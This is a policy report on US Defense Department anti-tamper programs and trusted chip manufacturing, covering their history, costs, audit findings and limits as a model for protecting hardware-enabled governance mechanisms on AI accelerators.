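# US Defense Department anti-tamper programs as a model for protecting governance mechanisms on AI chips

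## What the anti-tamper program is and how a weapon system goes through it

Anti-tamper is the US Department of Defense's term for engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in a system that someone else may hold or capture. The department has had a policy on it since 1999, because the United States sells weapons to allies and loses them in accidents and combat, and whoever ends up with one can take it apart. In the 1950s the Soviet Union obtained an AIM-9, an American air-to-air missile, and quickly produced a clone that NATO called the Atoll. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, use the case to explain why the program exists. An enemy can also do harm without copying anything. Their article opens with an imagined enemy who reads the software out of a crashed aircraft's missile and learns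 how to jam it.

AI accelerators, the data center chips built for training and running AI models, raise a similar problem. Some writers on AI governance want these chips to have hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into an accelerator or its server that verify or limit how people use the chip. Such a mechanism might report roughly where the chip is, record how much computing it has done, or disable it when a license expires. The mechanism must be protected from the chip's owner, who has the chip in their own building, possibly for years, and may want to remove the function.

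A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip, board, server or rack that resists or detects intrusion. A tamper-evident design, such as a seal that cannot be restored once broken, leaves lasting signs of intrusion for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive design detects intrusion and reacts at once, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector later examines the device, which American inspectors cannot do when a missile is in an enemy laboratory.

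### From a 1999 memorandum to Directive 5200.47E

The policy began in February 1999 with a memorandum from the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Jacques Gansler, on putting anti-tamper techniques into weapon programs. A memorandum in 2000 called for programs to routinely assess whether their technologies needed protection. Another, in January 2001, made the Air Force the Anti-Tamper Executive Agent, and the Secretary of the Air Force issues guidance for the whole Defense Department through a small office. Horgan wrote *Protect your Program's Secrets* for that office from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio.

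Much of the public record of how the policy worked in practice comes from two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) draws on data and interviews with officials from 17 programs, 12 of which reported having critical technologies, and includes in-depth studies of six. For *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), GAO held structured interviews with seven program offices and spoke to seven others that were not on the department's lists of programs considering or using anti-tamper. GAO picked these small samples by hand, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the later audit, GAO also did not judge whether any program's protection was good enough. Both audits are old, although some of the same complaints appear in Pentagon briefings from 2022 and 2023.

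The Executive Agent's office had two full-time staff during the earlier audit and four during the later one. In 2008, GAO called for a formal, departmentwide direction that explained how to carry out the policy and defined its key terms. One service's anti-tamper contact had told the auditors that program managers might disregard the memorandums because they were so broad. The department refused, saying its intelligence office was already updating a related directive. It did not issue a directive on anti-tamper itself until 4 September 2015. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), usually cited as Directive 5200.47E, cancelled the memorandums of 1999 and 2001.

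That directive is still in force. Its latest amendment, in December 2020, moved responsibility for it to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its *DoW Directives*, a list with entries as late as June 2026, includes the directive under the same office, with no newer amendment. In *Incorporation of Guidance on Releasability Requirements Prior to Arms Export Control Act*, a memorandum of 17 June 2026, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages foreign arms sales, lists the directive among the rules those sales must follow.

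Randy Woods, then the Pentagon's director for systems security engineering and anti-tamper, told an industry conference in 2022 that the department was updating the directive (Woods, 2022, *Critical Program Information Identification*). Four years later, the list still has no new version, and parts of the existing text no longer match the department's organization. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Policy responsible for the export side, but the department has since moved its arms-sales and technology-security agencies from Policy to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. It completed the move in February 2026 (Saliman, 2026, *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment*).

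### The four aims and the offices behind them

The directive commits the department to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" the exploitation of critical program information, the elements of a defense system whose compromise would deprive the US of a military advantage. It does not define the four verbs, but the engineering suggests what they mean. Attackers may be deterred if they expect to ruin the part and learn nothing. A hard coating over a chip impedes those who try anyway. A sensor detects drilling, and a circuit responds by erasing the keys. The protection must be cost-effective and fit both the damage a compromise would do and the exposure the department expects for the system. Anti-tamper is one tool for providing this protection, to be used "when warranted."

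The directive also lists the harms that anti-tamper should impede: the development of countermeasures, the unintended transfer of technology, and the alteration of a system. Huber and Scott wrote about copying and countermeasures, but alteration matters most for a hardware-enabled mechanism, because the holder of an AI accelerator is more likely to want to change what the chip does than to learn how to build one.

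Many offices share the work. The Under Secretary sets policy and approves the strategy for developing new techniques. The Anti-Tamper Executive Agent writes the technical guidance, compares anti-tamper plans across the department, organizes training, and confirms that a system meets its anti-tamper requirements before it is exported. Each military service and defense agency must have its own anti-tamper office and must plan, build and test the protection on its systems. The department's intelligence organizations supply information on threats, and the National Security Agency helps check that a system's encryption is as strong as the rest of its protection.

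The program manager bears most of the burden, being responsible for a weapon system's anti-tamper protection as well as its cost, schedule and performance. GAO pointed out in 2004 that anti-tamper competes with the manager's other goals because it takes money and time, usually without a budget of its own.

### Identifying critical program information

A program manager first has to decide what needs protecting. Since 2015 the official definition of critical program information (CPI) has covered capabilities that give American forces a technical advantage, including software algorithms and specific hardware on the system itself, its training equipment or its maintenance gear. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023) advises engineers to break the system down to the lowest level possible and look for attributes that exceed set performance thresholds. Some of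 what they find will be the program's own work, and some will come from components that another program developed. The definition excludes unmodified commercial products, so it would not cover an ordinary AI accelerator installed in a weapon.

The older documents use the term "critical technologies," which GAO found program managers interpreted very differently. One manager in the 2004 audit reported 400 critical technologies on a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager declared an entire system to be one critical technology, and the agency recommended breaking it down and identified about 15. Two managers said they had none, until the committee that oversees exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider. Yet another manager saw no need for anti-tamper because none of the program's critical technologies was classified, although the policy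 also covers unclassified technology. That program's office estimated that it had already lost 30 systems in military operations, and the department had reported that foreign parties were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

Errors like these in one program can expose technology in another. An intelligence official told GAO that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. An enemy who captured the unprotected system could have learned how to exploit both. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official thought the same thing could happen again. This was plausible because nobody had a complete view of which technologies programs across the department had judged critical. At the time, a program office could also decide it had no critical technologies without the agreement of its service's anti-tamper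 contact.

By 2008 the rules called for that agreement, but GAO found that the services could not agree on what "critical program information" and "critical technologies" meant. The Executive Agent counted all critical technologies as critical program information, while the Army counted only the state-of-the-art ones. The Navy used the first term for software and the second for hardware, and one joint program had included a company's proprietary information. An Air Force office had spent two years and tried several methods to identify its critical program information. The Navy was building a database so that programs could compare their lists, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it.

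The 2015 directive partly fixes this and should, in principle, prevent a repeat of the case of the two services. It takes its definition from a companion document, Instruction 5200.39, under which the Department of Defense (2015) expects programs to give equivalent protection to equivalent technology. The directive also assigns the Executive Agent to check anti-tamper plans across the department for mismatches, which is close to the central review GAO asked for in 2004.

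Shortly before Woods spoke in 2022, the defense industry's trade association complained to the Pentagon that identification of critical program information was "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable." The association worried about too much protection as well as too little, since guarding old technology takes money away from new capability. A year after that talk, Woods reported that more than 100 department and service documents used the term critical program information, with several competing definitions.

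### Assessing threat and exposure

Once program staff know what they have to protect, they must work out who might try to obtain it and how. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* teaches them to combine the consequence of a compromise, the system's exposure and the threat into one level of risk. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) identifies battlefield loss and export as the ways in which fielded systems become exposed to reverse engineering. For example, a missile sold to a dozen air forces is more exposed than a radar installed in Alaska.

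Threat is harder to judge, because it depends on foreign engineers' abilities and interests. In the procedure that Huber and Scott described in 1999, experts play the attacker. They ask who would want the technology and why, look for weak points, outline the attack, and estimate how much its success would harm the United States and how long it would take. The time estimate can change how much protection is justified. If commercial chips will overtake a custom military processor within three to five years, heavy spending on its protection may make little sense. Encryption that an enemy could eventually break may be adequate if the weapon will have left service by then.

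All of this depends on adequate intelligence, which GAO found in 2008 that programs did not always get. One program office requested several threat assessments, as the department's guidebook advised, but some contradicted one another and the office had to determine the real threat itself. An anti-tamper official said other programs had also received conflicting assessments, typically about how good a given country was at reverse engineering. Underestimating the threat leaves a program's technology exposed, while overestimating it means paying for unnecessary protection. Assessments could also be delayed. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that wrote them was unable to complete any for about six months of 2006, and one program office waited six to nine months for its own.

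The 2015 directive makes the Under Secretary for Intelligence responsible for collecting anti-tamper intelligence and distributing it to the Executive Agent and the services. The Executive Agent sets out what intelligence the community needs. The directive cannot ensure that analysts agree, and in 2022 industry was still complaining about a shortage of intelligence support.

### Choosing the level of protection and the techniques

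The level of protection depends on how serious the consequences of a compromise would be. According to Woods, the department measures those consequences by the effect on American military advantage and by the time and resources the country would need to regain it. The program then looks for techniques that provide the required level of protection.

The department says little in public about those techniques, and it usually classifies which ones a given weapon carries, because that knowledge would help an attacker. GAO could describe two. Software encryption scrambles a program's instructions so they are unintelligible until deciphered. A thin opaque coating on microelectronic parts makes them difficult to extract or dissect without destroying them. A weapon program can use both by putting encrypted data on a coated chip, so that an attacker who gets through one layer still faces another.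 Huber and Scott also describe components that destroy themselves, and they warn that a repair depot must still be able to open the lid. When the Executive Agent's office sought bids for new anti-tamper technology in 2022, it named secure processing, "volume protection and sensors," and cryptographic protection as areas of interest, according to GovConWire's *DOD Solicits Proposals for $499M Anti-Tamper Tech Development Contract* (2022). Volume protection presumably means guarding a whole enclosed space, as a secure enclosure does, rather than a single part.

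None of these techniques is foolproof, as Huber and Scott acknowledge. They can only delay an attacker, so Huber and Scott suggest weighing the length of the delay against the cost. If anti-tamper costs $10 million and holds an attacker off for five years, it would add 20 percent to a program's $50 million budget for research, development and testing, which is a lot for a fairly short delay. If the same $10 million protected a much larger program for ten years, it would look like good value.

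Somebody has to supply the number of years, and programs have struggled with this. In 2004 program managers told GAO that they needed help choosing techniques, and the department was still developing a system for rating them. In 2008, four of the five programs GAO spoke to that had reached this step had difficulty working out how much protection was enough. One official feared that the program's solution might not stop reverse engineering. Another office could not choose between competing contractors because it could not tell what level of protection it needed. A third assumed that meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of information security requirements also took care of anti-tamper. Department officials agreed that the two overlap but said that meeting one set of requirements does not guarantee meeting the other. The Missile Defense Agency had built a risk model to help determine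 how much protection was needed, but the Executive Agent and the services found it too long and complex to use.

Four out of five is a tiny sample, but these offices had experience with the step, and everything else depends on the question they could not answer. The 2015 directive doesn't answer it either, leaving the matter to the Executive Agent's technical guidance, the latest version of which is the "AT Framework." According to the DoD Executive Agent for Anti-Tamper's *Anti-Tamper Framework Training*, courses through 2025 taught staff the framework's analyses and techniques and then applied them to a fictional system. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the framework has made the choice easier.

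### The plan, the independent evaluation and the export check

The program manager's decisions go into an anti-tamper plan, an appendix to the program's wider protection plan. Under the directive, the anti-tamper plan records the critical program information and how critical each item is, the level of protection, the techniques and how the program will build them in, the plan for evaluating them, and, where relevant, how the program will manage its cryptographic keys. In the schedule that Woods presented in 2022, a concept version is due 105 days before Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the system's technology. Initial and final versions follow as the design becomes more settled. The work starts early because adding anti-tamper to a frozen design is extremely expensive, as Huber and Scott found in 1999.

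People outside the program then evaluate what it has built. In 2008 a team drawn from the services and agencies checked that the protection would do its job and that each measure worked to specification. The directive makes each service or agency responsible for these "program-independent" evaluations, in line with the Executive Agent's guidance. The evaluators are therefore independent of the program manager, but not of the department that wants the weapon. For weapons that American forces will use themselves, Woods says that experts review the final design and report to the program on how effective the protection is and what risk remains. The report supports a decision to accept that risk rather than giving the design a simple pass or fail.

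Exports face stricter requirements, which have tightened over the years. In *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance* (2005), DSCA told whoever was handling a sale to coordinate with the Executive Agent before proposing to transfer anything that contained critical program information. The buyer learned only that the equipment might contain anti-tamper protection, which would not affect operation or maintenance if the buyer followed the technical documentation.

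Under the DSCA memorandum of June 2026, the Executive Agent must approve the anti-tamper plan in writing before the department sends Congress the formal notice that large sales require. If the system contains no critical program information, the service handling the sale must document this. The sale price must include the cost of the protection. Before any hardware leaves the country, the protection must pass its verification and validation tests, and the Executive Agent must agree to the export in writing.

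The program's duties continue after that. Woods lists events after which a program should reconsider its protection, including a known compromise, a change in foreign skill or interest, and commercial progress that wipes out the advantage. In the last case, the program can drop the designation and stop paying to protect something anyone can buy.

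## What anti-tamper protection has cost and what is known of its effectiveness

Nobody outside the government knows what anti-tamper protection costs in total, and the Defense Department may not know either. When GAO first audited the policy, the department had not systematically collected cost data from its programs. Officials said the costs were hard to separate from other development and production costs. The best public evidence is still the handful of cases that GAO gathered in 2003 and published in 2004. GAO did not name the weapons, and most of the figures are estimates of future spending.

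### What five programs paid or expected to pay

Anti-tamper protection raised the cost of designing and producing a receiver unit in one program that was upgrading its system. An official estimated that it added $31 million, or 10 percent, to total unit cost. That implies a total of about $310 million before the increase, so the estimate presumably covers the whole production run, but GAO did not report how many receivers the services planned to buy. Officials feared that the military service buying the most receivers might have to buy fewer.

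Another program office estimated that it needed a $56 million budget increase, also 10 percent, to pay for the protection it wanted. Its existing budget could not cover this, so the program manager asked for separate funding and was waiting for it before attempting any anti-tamper work. GAO mentions one program for which Congress had authorized separate anti-tamper money.

In the most detailed case, the contractor first estimated that anti-tamper protection would cost $35 million. The program office rejected some of the proposed techniques and signed a $12.5 million contract modification for design, implementation and testing. The saving therefore came from buying less protection, and an outsider cannot tell whether the rejected techniques were important. The contractor also estimated that protection might add $3,372 to the price of each unit in future production lots, a figure the two sides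 were still negotiating. Program officials said that anti-tamper had contributed to a six-month delay.

A fourth program needed an estimated $87 million to protect two critical technologies, using several techniques for each. It expected to spend half the money on testing, and the work might take five years. The program would add the protection only if the government approved the system for export, and it planned to revise the estimate then.

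The last case was an international program that had lost 60 days waiting for its contractor to estimate the cost of anti-tamper protection. Its officials thought further delays and higher costs were likely. International programs can pay considerably more for this protection than other programs, partly because the American and foreign versions of a system may need different techniques.

Two estimates of 10 percent are not much evidence that this is the normal cost. GAO was also reviewing a new policy that applied to several programs already in development, which probably made anti-tamper more expensive for them than for a program that planned for it from the start.

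### Why late additions cost more

By the time a weapon nears production, its engineers have settled the layout of the electronics, the cooling and the connections, and have tested the parts together. Adding anti-tamper protection at that stage may force them to change finished designs and repeat the tests. A coating over a circuit board, for instance, may trap heat or strain the joints beneath it, problems the engineers could have designed around earlier in development.

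Two of the programs in GAO's earlier audit had this kind of trouble with coatings. In one, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system, and nobody discovered the problems until just before production. The coating made the system malfunction, so the program got a temporary waiver to run an initial development test without the coating. The program office and its contractor were still working on a fix when GAO reported.

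The other program had hoped to copy a similar program's techniques but could not. It tried a generic coating instead, and the system malfunctioned. The program office then turned to a national laboratory, whose solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other protective methods that worked. GAO does not report the cost of these attempts.

Sometimes the protection a program needs has not been developed yet. One program needed advanced protection for miniaturized internal components, but the research due to deliver it in 2002 had been delayed until 2006, and officials were unsure that the result would suit their system. In the meantime, the department let the program rely on guards and locks. When the system was in a foreign country, American military personnel kept it in a protected room, an arrangement that defense officials considered potentially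 less reliable than anti-tamper protection.

Waiting to add protection can also mean that American forces use an unprotected weapon. One program had just received approval to begin system development when the anti-tamper policy came out, and its officials already thought it was too late to comply. They obtained an interim waiver and planned to add protection only if the system went abroad. GAO pointed out in 2008 that a program whose chosen techniques prove too weak may also have to retrofit stronger ones, which adds cost and can degrade the weapon's performance.

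### Newer figures from the central budget

GAO's later audit contains no new program costs, so the public figures for individual weapons are more than 20 years old. The budget of the Anti-Tamper Executive Agent is much better documented. GAO put it at about $8 million a year in the earlier audit, when the office had two full-time staff. The Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2004), a budget justification sent to Congress, lists $8.5 million for fiscal year 2003 and slightly lower forecasts for each year from 2005 to 2009.

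The forecast was badly wrong. By 2008 the office was spending $12.4 million with a staff of four, and the Air Force requested $47.3 million for 2010 (*Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent*, 2009). Nearly three quarters of the request was for technology development, aimed at protection that needed less power and space and was harder for a nation with the best reverse engineering tools to detect.

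Spending later fell, then rose again. It was $25.7 million in 2014 and $50.7 million in 2022, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a page of government budget data. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists $65.4 million for 2025, $62.8 million for 2026, and a request for $130.6 million for 2027. The table includes no explanation for the doubling.

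This money pays for the department's shared work. The Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019) describes research, laboratories, training, intelligence support and the evaluation of protection on weapons from all the services, as well as the Air Force's own anti-tamper office. The document lists $6.1 million for program management in 2020, covering civilian pay, outside support and travel. The office therefore probably has more than its earlier four staff, although the document gives no headcount. The Army requested $7.5 million for 2025 under a separate budget line for anti-tamper support, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Support*.

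Each weapon's own program pays most of the cost of designing protection for that weapon, such as a missile or radar, and installing it on every unit. The growth of the central budget therefore shows that the department takes anti-tamper more seriously than it did in 2003, but not whether protecting a weapon has become cheaper.

### What these costs would mean for an AI accelerator

Among GAO's cases, only the contract with the $3,372 unit charge separates a one-time cost from a recurring one, so it is useful for a rough calculation about AI accelerators, which manufacturers produce in far larger numbers than most weapons. The illustrative example below spreads the $12.5 million contract over either a thousand or a million accelerators, each assumed to cost $30,000.

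| Illustrative cost per unit | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the $12.5 million contract | $12,500 | $12.50 |
| Recurring charge | $3,372 | $3,372 |
| Total | $15,872 | $3,384.50 |
| Total as a share of a $30,000 accelerator | 53% | 11% |

Spread over a million units, the design cost of even the $87 million program would be only $87 per chip. The recurring charge does not shrink in this way, and it alone is about 11 percent of the accelerator's price.

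Whether 11 percent is too much depends on who wants the protection and why. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a mechanism in which a small processor checks how an accelerator is used and a secure enclosure protects it from tampering. Petrie and Aarne want the mechanism to add no significant burden for AI developers. Their rough guess is that the highest acceptable cost increase might be 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required the mechanism, and 20 percent if it had high-level support.

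These tolerances apply to the increase in a data center's total cost, which includes buildings, networks, power equipment and cooling as well as chips. If accelerators account for half of that total, a charge of $3,372 per chip would raise it by 5.6 percent, slightly above the tolerance under regulation. To keep the increase within 1 to 2 percent, protection would have to cost no more than about $600 to $1,200 per chip.

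US consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2003, so $3,372 then would be about $6,000 now, or 20 percent of the assumed accelerator price and 10 percent of the data center's cost. This adjustment is crude because the prices of electronics and skilled engineering labor have not moved in line with consumer prices overall.

The bigger weakness is that the $3,372 was a contractor's opening estimate for unknown techniques on an unknown weapon, and GAO did not report what the government finally paid. Mass production might bring the cost far below that, but a tamper-responsive enclosure around a hot, powerful chip might cost more than whatever the contractor had in mind. The calculation is not a reliable guide to price, but it suggests that designers of protection for AI chips should worry much more about the cost of each copy than about the cost of the design.

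Spreading development costs over a million chips lowers the cost per chip but does not shorten the delay. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted their mechanism to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The $87 million program was expected to need up to five years for two technologies.

### Whether the protection works

Anti-tamper protection is meant only to delay attackers, so it has not necessarily failed if a foreign laboratory eventually opens a protected component. An analyst judging its effectiveness would need to know how long skilled attackers take to get through it and how long they would have taken without it. The department pays people to look for weaknesses. In 2008 the Air Force's central anti-tamper budget included $5.2 million for assessments, most of which went to Sandia National Laboratories, and another $3.1 million for verifying and validating protection. The results are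 not public. In the 2019 budget justification, the detailed breakdown of funding is classified, and the section on performance metrics refers readers to a general Air Force budget book.

The secrecy is understandable, but it means outsiders know very little about how well the protection works. They know that independent evaluators examine it, but not how often it fails, how strict the evaluators are, or whether the evaluators' estimates of delay have matched how long it actually delayed foreign laboratories.

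GAO's auditors can see more information than the public, but they did not establish whether anti-tamper protection works. The difficulties they found in program offices are reasons to expect that some weapons had too little protection, but do not show that an enemy defeated the protection.

### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO made five recommendations in 2004, and the department fully or partly agreed with all of them. GAO later closed three as implemented, citing an instruction the department issued in July 2008. The instruction called for a database of critical program information, training in identifying it, and procedures for identifying and protecting it early in development.

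The department did not carry out the other two recommendations, which bear most directly on cost and effectiveness. The first was for the Executive Agent to monitor the value of generic anti-tamper techniques and evaluate whether its tools helped program managers. The department paid Sandia to study the techniques and their general effectiveness, but GAO had asked for continuing monitoring and considered the study a one-time snapshot. The second was for a business case showing whether the program's organization and resources were adequate. The department used its ordinary budget process instead.

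GAO closed both of its 2008 recommendations as implemented. One was for more tools, and the department responded by issuing anti-tamper guidelines and setting up a two-day course. The other was for departmentwide direction, and GAO accepted a manual that the department was still writing and hoped to finish by October 2013. Closing the recommendations did not mean that GAO had found the protection effective.

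In 2020, GAO's web page *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests* still called for performance metrics on the effectiveness and timeliness of several programs' processes, including anti-tamper. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) examined a wider effort by a Pentagon task force to identify critical technologies and assign measures to protect them. The task force had not chosen any metrics for judging whether those measures were sufficient. It was considering leaving that judgment to the program offices and had no plans for department-wide metrics.

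The Anti-Tamper Executive Agent never formally received the Defense Department's 2019 list of critical programs and technologies, and its staff instead got the list through contacts in the military services. GAO recommended metrics for individual programs and for the whole department, but the department only partly agreed. GAO (2022) reported in March 2022 that this recommendation was still open, although the department had carried out the audit's other two.

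The 2021 findings cover much more than anti-tamper, and the task force had started with measures for protecting sensitive unclassified information. The findings do not show that the Executive Agent lacks classified measurements of its own. But secrecy alone cannot explain the lack of evidence, because GAO questioned the responsible officials and twice found that the department was not regularly measuring whether protection worked, once for anti-tamper techniques and once for its critical technologies in general.

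### What lost weapons can and cannot show

Actual losses might be a better test of anti-tamper protection. The best-known recent case is the RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Iranian officials later said they had extracted data from it, and in 2014 they displayed what they said was a copy.

This case is weak evidence about how well anti-tamper works, because the public does not know which protection the drone carried, if any. Engineers can measure and imitate an airframe without reading any protected chips, so a convincing copy of the outside would not show that Iran had extracted data from the electronics. Iran also had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If Iran never managed to read the most sensitive components, the protection may have stopped it, but the drone may also have held little worth reading, or Iranian engineers may have lacked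 the skill.

Other losses also don't show how well anti-tamper works. The manager of the program that had lost an estimated 30 systems saw no need for anti-tamper, so those losses could at most have shown what happens without protection, and GAO did not report whether anyone had reverse engineered the technology. The Soviets copied the AIM-9 decades before the anti-tamper policy existed.

Anti-tamper protection would clearly have failed if a foreign laboratory had opened a protected component soon enough to copy the technology or develop a countermeasure while the weapon was still useful. Neither GAO's audits nor the budget documents describe such a case, or one in which protection demonstrably held. A government would have reason to keep both kinds of case secret.

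## Securing the manufacture of military chips

Anti-tamper protection assumes that the chip was sound when it left the factory. If somebody altered it during production, a coating or a secure enclosure cannot undo the change. An attacker who can change a chip's design files might add a small circuit that leaks its encryption keys when it receives a certain signal. A weapon containing the chip could pass its ordinary tests, and the enemy would never need to open it. An altered chip cannot be wiped clean like an infected computer. The only remedy is to replace it, as Harriet Goldman of the nonprofit research organization MITRE told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016).

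Someone who steals the design files can also study a chip's protection without capturing a weapon. A factory can also make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the extras. Brett Hamilton of the Naval Surface Warfare Center told the same workshop about this unlicensed overproduction, black-market sales of chips that had failed factory tests, and copies based on stolen designs. Such diversion would be a serious problem for AI accelerators, because a hardware-enabled mechanism is useless on a chip that leaves the factory without being recorded before anyone activates the mechanism.

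### How the trusted foundry program works

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and a trusted foundry is one that the Defense Department has accredited to make sensitive military chips under security controls. In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure the supply of such chips, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the trusted foundry program in 2004 by contracting with IBM. IBM was then the only US-based company able to meet the government's need for leading-edge trusted chips, a GAO director told Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015).

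In 2006 the department opened the program to firms that made older types of chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon engineering agency in California, accredits them stage by stage:

- **Design:** engineers turn the customer's requirements into a circuit layout.
- **Aggregation and brokering:** a firm gathers small orders, often so that several designs can share one wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips.
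- **Masks:** a specialist makes the stencils that project the circuit pattern onto the wafer.
- **Fabrication:** the foundry builds the circuits, and another firm may process the finished wafers further.
- **Packaging and test:** workers cut the wafer into chips, mount them in housings and check that they work.

Accreditation includes security clearances for the facility and its staff. It is meant to prevent people from inserting malicious content into the chip or leaking sensitive information from the factory. A supplier may be accredited for only some stages of production, so a customer who wants full protection needs an accredited firm at every stage.

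Instruction 5200.44, a 2012 Department of Defense policy, requires programs to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use. The program manager's staff must identify the critical chips in the program's protection plan, then find accredited suppliers or ask for a waiver. For the most advanced trusted plants, they can go through the Trusted Access Program Office, which NSA set up. The office pools military demand, supplies ready-made circuit designs and supports customers, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led this review with a panel of 27 experts.

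The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips the department uses. Only about 2 percent of its chips come through the trusted supply chain, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

### Dependence on IBM and the cost of small orders

The program depended on IBM for its most advanced chips. By August 2014 the department had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of which could fabricate chips, but industry officials told GAO that defense programs hardly used these suppliers because they lacked the right technology. GAO then counted any process of 90 nanometers or smaller as leading-edge (smaller numbers mean newer processes). The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, had called for urgent action on chip supply in 2005, but Mak found that the department's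 strategy did not address the risk of relying on a single source.

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the US. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, which Coleman cites as a sign of the industry's harsh economics. The sale voided the security clearances of both plants the program used. GlobalFoundries promised to keep supplying the government until at least 2018, and GAO found no near-term alternative. At the 2016 workshop, Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that "the trusted foundry era is over" for advanced processes.

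The program survived, but mainly for older technology. In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract that allows the department to spend up to $3.1 billion. The first award was $17.3 million, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The company's most advanced accredited process is 12 nanometers, and it was accredited only in March 2023. By then TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, was already selling 3-nanometer chips.

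The underlying problem is that military chip orders are small. A leading-edge plant costs billions of dollars, and developing one advanced chip can cost up to a billion, so manufacturers need customers who buy millions of copies. Even increasing a military order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would not be enough, according to the National Academies. The National Academies also found that leading chip firms sometimes actively avoid defense business.

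A government-run foundry has the same problem in a more extreme form. The Defense Microelectronics Activity spent $32.4 million maintaining its own between January 2014 and July 2019 and used it to supply five lots of wafers, at about $6.5 million per lot. The National Academies committee nevertheless thought this might be a modest price for keeping an important old weapon working.

The same committee considered what would have happened if the department had tried to build its own AI supercomputer around 2018, when commercial firms were starting to do so. The department's security rules would have limited it to trusted 90-nanometer chips, a technology well over a decade old. In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official concluded that the trusted foundry approach to buying custom chips had failed.

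### Buying commercial chips and checking the evidence

The official wanted the department to buy chips from commercial factories and judge them by evidence about how they were made, an approach the Pentagon calls microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Coleman says this approach relies on trusting data, unlike the trusted foundry program, which relies on trusting people.

Modern chip factories already record what happens to each batch of wafers, because small deviations ruin chips. An independent reviewer can use these records to look for tampering. If a batch sat idle for an unexplained period, someone may have had a chance to interfere with it. If the factory treated a military batch differently from other batches, the reviewer can ask why. The records can also show whether the factory made more chips than the customer ordered. Before production, the reviewer can check the design files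 for circuits that should not be there.

The method grew out of a military GPS receiver whose designers needed a chip that no accredited supplier could make. The Pentagon refused to exempt the program from the rules, so the program's staff worked out how to control the risks of using a commercial foundry. The department eventually approved their approach as a pilot. The staff also kept military features out of the chip until after manufacture, so that the factory would never handle them. Getting access to the technology took more than two years.

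The department then tested the method on three chips, two designed by BAE and one by Raytheon. Intel and GlobalFoundries had fabricated them by May 2023. Factories and designers were already collecting all the data reviewers wanted, except the country of origin. The reviewers found inconsistencies, gaps in the design data and previously undetected vulnerabilities. They had difficulty getting the data, however, because companies that license circuit designs and software restrict who may see them. This difficulty arose even though everyone involved was working for the US government, which is discouraging for the prospect of rival governments sharing such data.

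Coleman's panel called the method promising but immature, and objected to its name because nobody can quantify assurance. The department had told its Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until the method was "proven" to protect chips at least as well as trusted foundries do. The panel disputed this requirement because nobody can prove that cleared workers have not sabotaged a chip either. It wanted the department to use clearances to protect secrets and data checks to protect chips from alteration.

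The panel's most useful finding for AI chips is that the risk of alteration is high during design, packaging, testing and configuration, but only medium to low while a factory makes the masks and wafers. An attacker would find it extremely hard to change a modern wafer process without anyone noticing. Past security efforts had nonetheless concentrated on masks and wafers.

### Policy and funding in late 2026

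The transition has been slow. Congress required the department to set security standards for its chip purchases by January 2021. NSA published its first detailed guidance on assurance for fully custom chips on 25 August 2026, according to the agency's list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. According to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026), the guidance includes a catalog of 18 kinds of compromise and the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance. The required level depends on how critical the chip is to its system and how much harm the country would suffer if that system failed.

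The guidance leaves the trusted foundry program in place. According to a summary by Rambus, which sells chip security technology, defense programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add checks wherever part of the work happens outside accredited firms. The guidance is mainly for packages containing a single chip. Modern AI accelerators usually combine one or more processors with stacks of memory in one package, so even the newest military guidance would only partly apply to them.

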